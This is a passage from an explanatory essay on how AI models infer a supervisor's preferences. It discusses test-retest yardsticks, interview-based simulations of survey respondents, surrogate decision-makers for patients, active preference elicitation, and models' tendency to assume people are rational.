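A student can score high on this measure by copying the supervisor's errors. The supervisor gives the same wrong refund limit every time, so a student that repeats it scores 100% on those questions and one that corrects it scores zero. The timing of the second test also matters. If the supervisor always labels late in the day, the preference for brisk replies looks completely stable, but a second test in the morning would make the same labels look unreliable. People may also remember their first answers if the second test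 comes too soon, or change their minds if it comes much later.

### Simulating people from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised with newer models) makes the most ambitious use of this yardstick, in a study of simulated individuals. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, test and games.

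The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about one participant at a time and asked it to answer as that person would. They withheld the person's answer to each target question and removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The last column below, which is not from the study, places each method on a scale where always giving the most common answer scores 0% and the person's own agreement with themselves scores 100%.

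| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics, such as age and party | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Both, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

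Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer, while predictions from interviews were much more accurate. The first version of the study reported 85% accuracy for interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was the raw rate of matching answers divided by the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again. This calculation can make a weak method look accurate. On the new data, always giving the most common answer would score 75%.

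The interview also made the simulations more individual. With only demographics, the model's answers matched the real person's 61% of the time and those of a generic simulation, which knew nothing about the person, 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the person's 73% of the time and the generic simulation's 64%. So a student with enough evidence about a person can move away from the majority view toward that person's.

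Some of this is retrieval. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, usually in reply to a question on another topic. For about four in ten more, they contained clues from which the model could infer an answer. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a boss.

The survey, however, measures opinions that people can state, while the games come closer to preferences that people reveal only by choosing. The interviews didn't improve predictions in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations had an average error of 0.27 to 0.29, whatever information they were given. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when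 money or reputation is at stake. Similarly, a supervisor's description of a considerate reply might not show which replies they would choose.

### Choosing for patients who cannot speak

Relatives of an unconscious patient face this prediction problem when doctors ask them what the patient would have wanted. In a 2006 review, *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

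Ethicists have proposed statistical predictors that would estimate a patient's choice from what similar people say they want. If 70% of people would refuse a ventilator in a certain condition, a predictor that always answers "refuse" is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the relatives in the review, but it is wrong about every patient who would have accepted. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal predictor, a language model trained on things the patient had written or said. Park and colleagues' survey results make it plausible that such material would help, although opinions about society are very different from decisions about a ventilator.

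The studies of relatives score their predictions against patients' own answers about imagined illnesses, given while the patients are still well enough to respond. Those answers have all the problems of the supervisor's labels. A patient might refuse a ventilator because they believe nobody ever comes off one. A predictor that matches the refusal is scored as accurate, but it has copied an error that the patient would have corrected on hearing the truth. Another patient might understand the facts but feel differently once ill. Asking the same healthy person twice wouldn't reveal either problem.

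A relative who knows why the patient refused can sometimes do better than a predictor that knows only the answer. The relative can set the refusal aside if it came from the false belief, but not if the patient hated the thought of depending on a machine even for a week. A student that predicts the choice without the reason can't tell these patients apart, so whoever collects the answers would need to explain the treatment first and record people's reasons.

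### Questions that draw out a rule

A student that can talk to its supervisor doesn't have to rely on old answers. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes and then predict their judgments on new cases, a method they call generative active task elicitation. The model reads the conversation so far, writes a question meant to be informative and easy to answer, and repeats this until time runs out. It then uses the whole conversation to estimate how likely the person is to say yes to each new case.

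In the shop, the student might have the supervisor judge whether an apology is still considerate when the shop did nothing wrong, and then whether it helps a customer who only wants a tracking number. If the supervisor says no both times, the student might infer that the supervisor values attending to the customer's needs more than apologizing. The supervisor only has to judge cases, which they can already do, and never has to state the rule.

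The experiment had 388 participants and three topics: which articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 questioned some participants in one of three ways, asking them to judge invented cases, answer yes-or-no questions or answer open questions. Others wrote a short description of their preferences or, for the articles topic, labeled real examples.

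Asking people questions led to better predictions than having them write descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat written descriptions on every topic, though the difference for stealing bread could have been due to chance. For articles, questioning also clearly beat having people label examples. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring.

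The model's predictions were slightly worse when it was given written descriptions of email rules than when it was given no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". That judgment was probably a better guide to what they wanted than the rule they had given. This is consistent with a tacit preference, but the participant might also have changed their mind on seeing an example they hadn't considered.

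A few questions may be enough for a model to predict a person's answers almost as well as it could from a long interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, the simulations still matched 67.1% of survey answers, compared with 69.4% with the full interview. The researchers suspect that once a model has the relevant information, more detail barely changes its predictions.

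Questioning people might also create the preferences it seems to find. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared how many people said yes to each test case after GPT-4 questioned them with how many did after writing a description, and saw no shift. This suggests GPT-4 did not steer everyone in one direction, but the comparison would miss opposite changes in different people, which cancel out. It could also miss a small shift, because with 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, the share saying yes to a single case is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Writing a description also makes people think, so both groups could have formed their preferences during the experiment.

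Labels the supervisor gave before the conversation are a better check. Suppose the student model learns the rule about attention to the customer's needs by questioning the supervisor, and the rule then predicts last month's labels better than anything the model had learned from other labels. The questions can't have influenced those labels, so the preference was probably there already. If the rule predicts only labels given after the conversation, the supervisor may have adopted it during the conversation. They may still endorse it, as some of the students who revised their investment choices did, but the model shouldn't use it to reinterpret what the supervisor meant before.

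A question that uncovered the late-shift habit or the refund error would also pass this check, because old labels reflect these as well as the supervisor's values. The student would still need to ask whether the supervisor stands by the rule.

### When models expect people to be rational

Both prediction and questioning depend on how the student interprets what people do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using a large set of choices between gambles. For example, someone might choose between $45 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a person who cared only about the average would take it, but many people prefer the certain money.

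The researchers asked language models to reason step by step and predict what a person would choose in each of 9,831 problems. They compared the predictions with real choices and with a rule that always picks the option worth more on average.

| Who chose or predicted | Correlation with the highest average payoff | Correlation with people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
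| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's predictions followed the rule almost perfectly, while people followed it only loosely. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were less rational but mostly no better at predicting people. When asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were closer to the human choices than its predictions for humans were. One possible cause is that editors remove mistakes from books and articles, so models learn from text in which people seem more logical than they are.

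These models are now old, but newer ones show the same tendency. Park and colleagues found that their simulated people came closer to maximising earnings in the economic games than real people did. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced seven other distortions by about half but left this one unchanged. Training a model on other participants' choices didn't remove it either, and instead made the simulated people too generous. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models standing in for participants in business experiments reproduced the direction of human biases, but their decisions were on average closer to optimal than people's.

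Evidence about the choices models make for themselves is more mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering choose the option with the highest expected gain unless told otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people do, but often answer questions about beliefs rationally. A model that chooses rationally could still predict that people won't, so these results are only indirect evidence of how a student would interpret its supervisor.

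A student model that assumes its supervisor is rational is likely to mistake the supervisor's errors for preferences. For example, it might interpret the late-shift labels as a real preference for brisk replies in the evening.

People might not notice the problem, because they make the same assumption about one another. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o which items someone had chosen from several sets and asked it to infer what that person liked. Its inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. A trainer who judges the student's account of the supervisor by whether it sounds right could therefore approve one that treats the supervisor's mistakes as preferences. The supervisor is better placed to object, at least to the mistakes they recognise.
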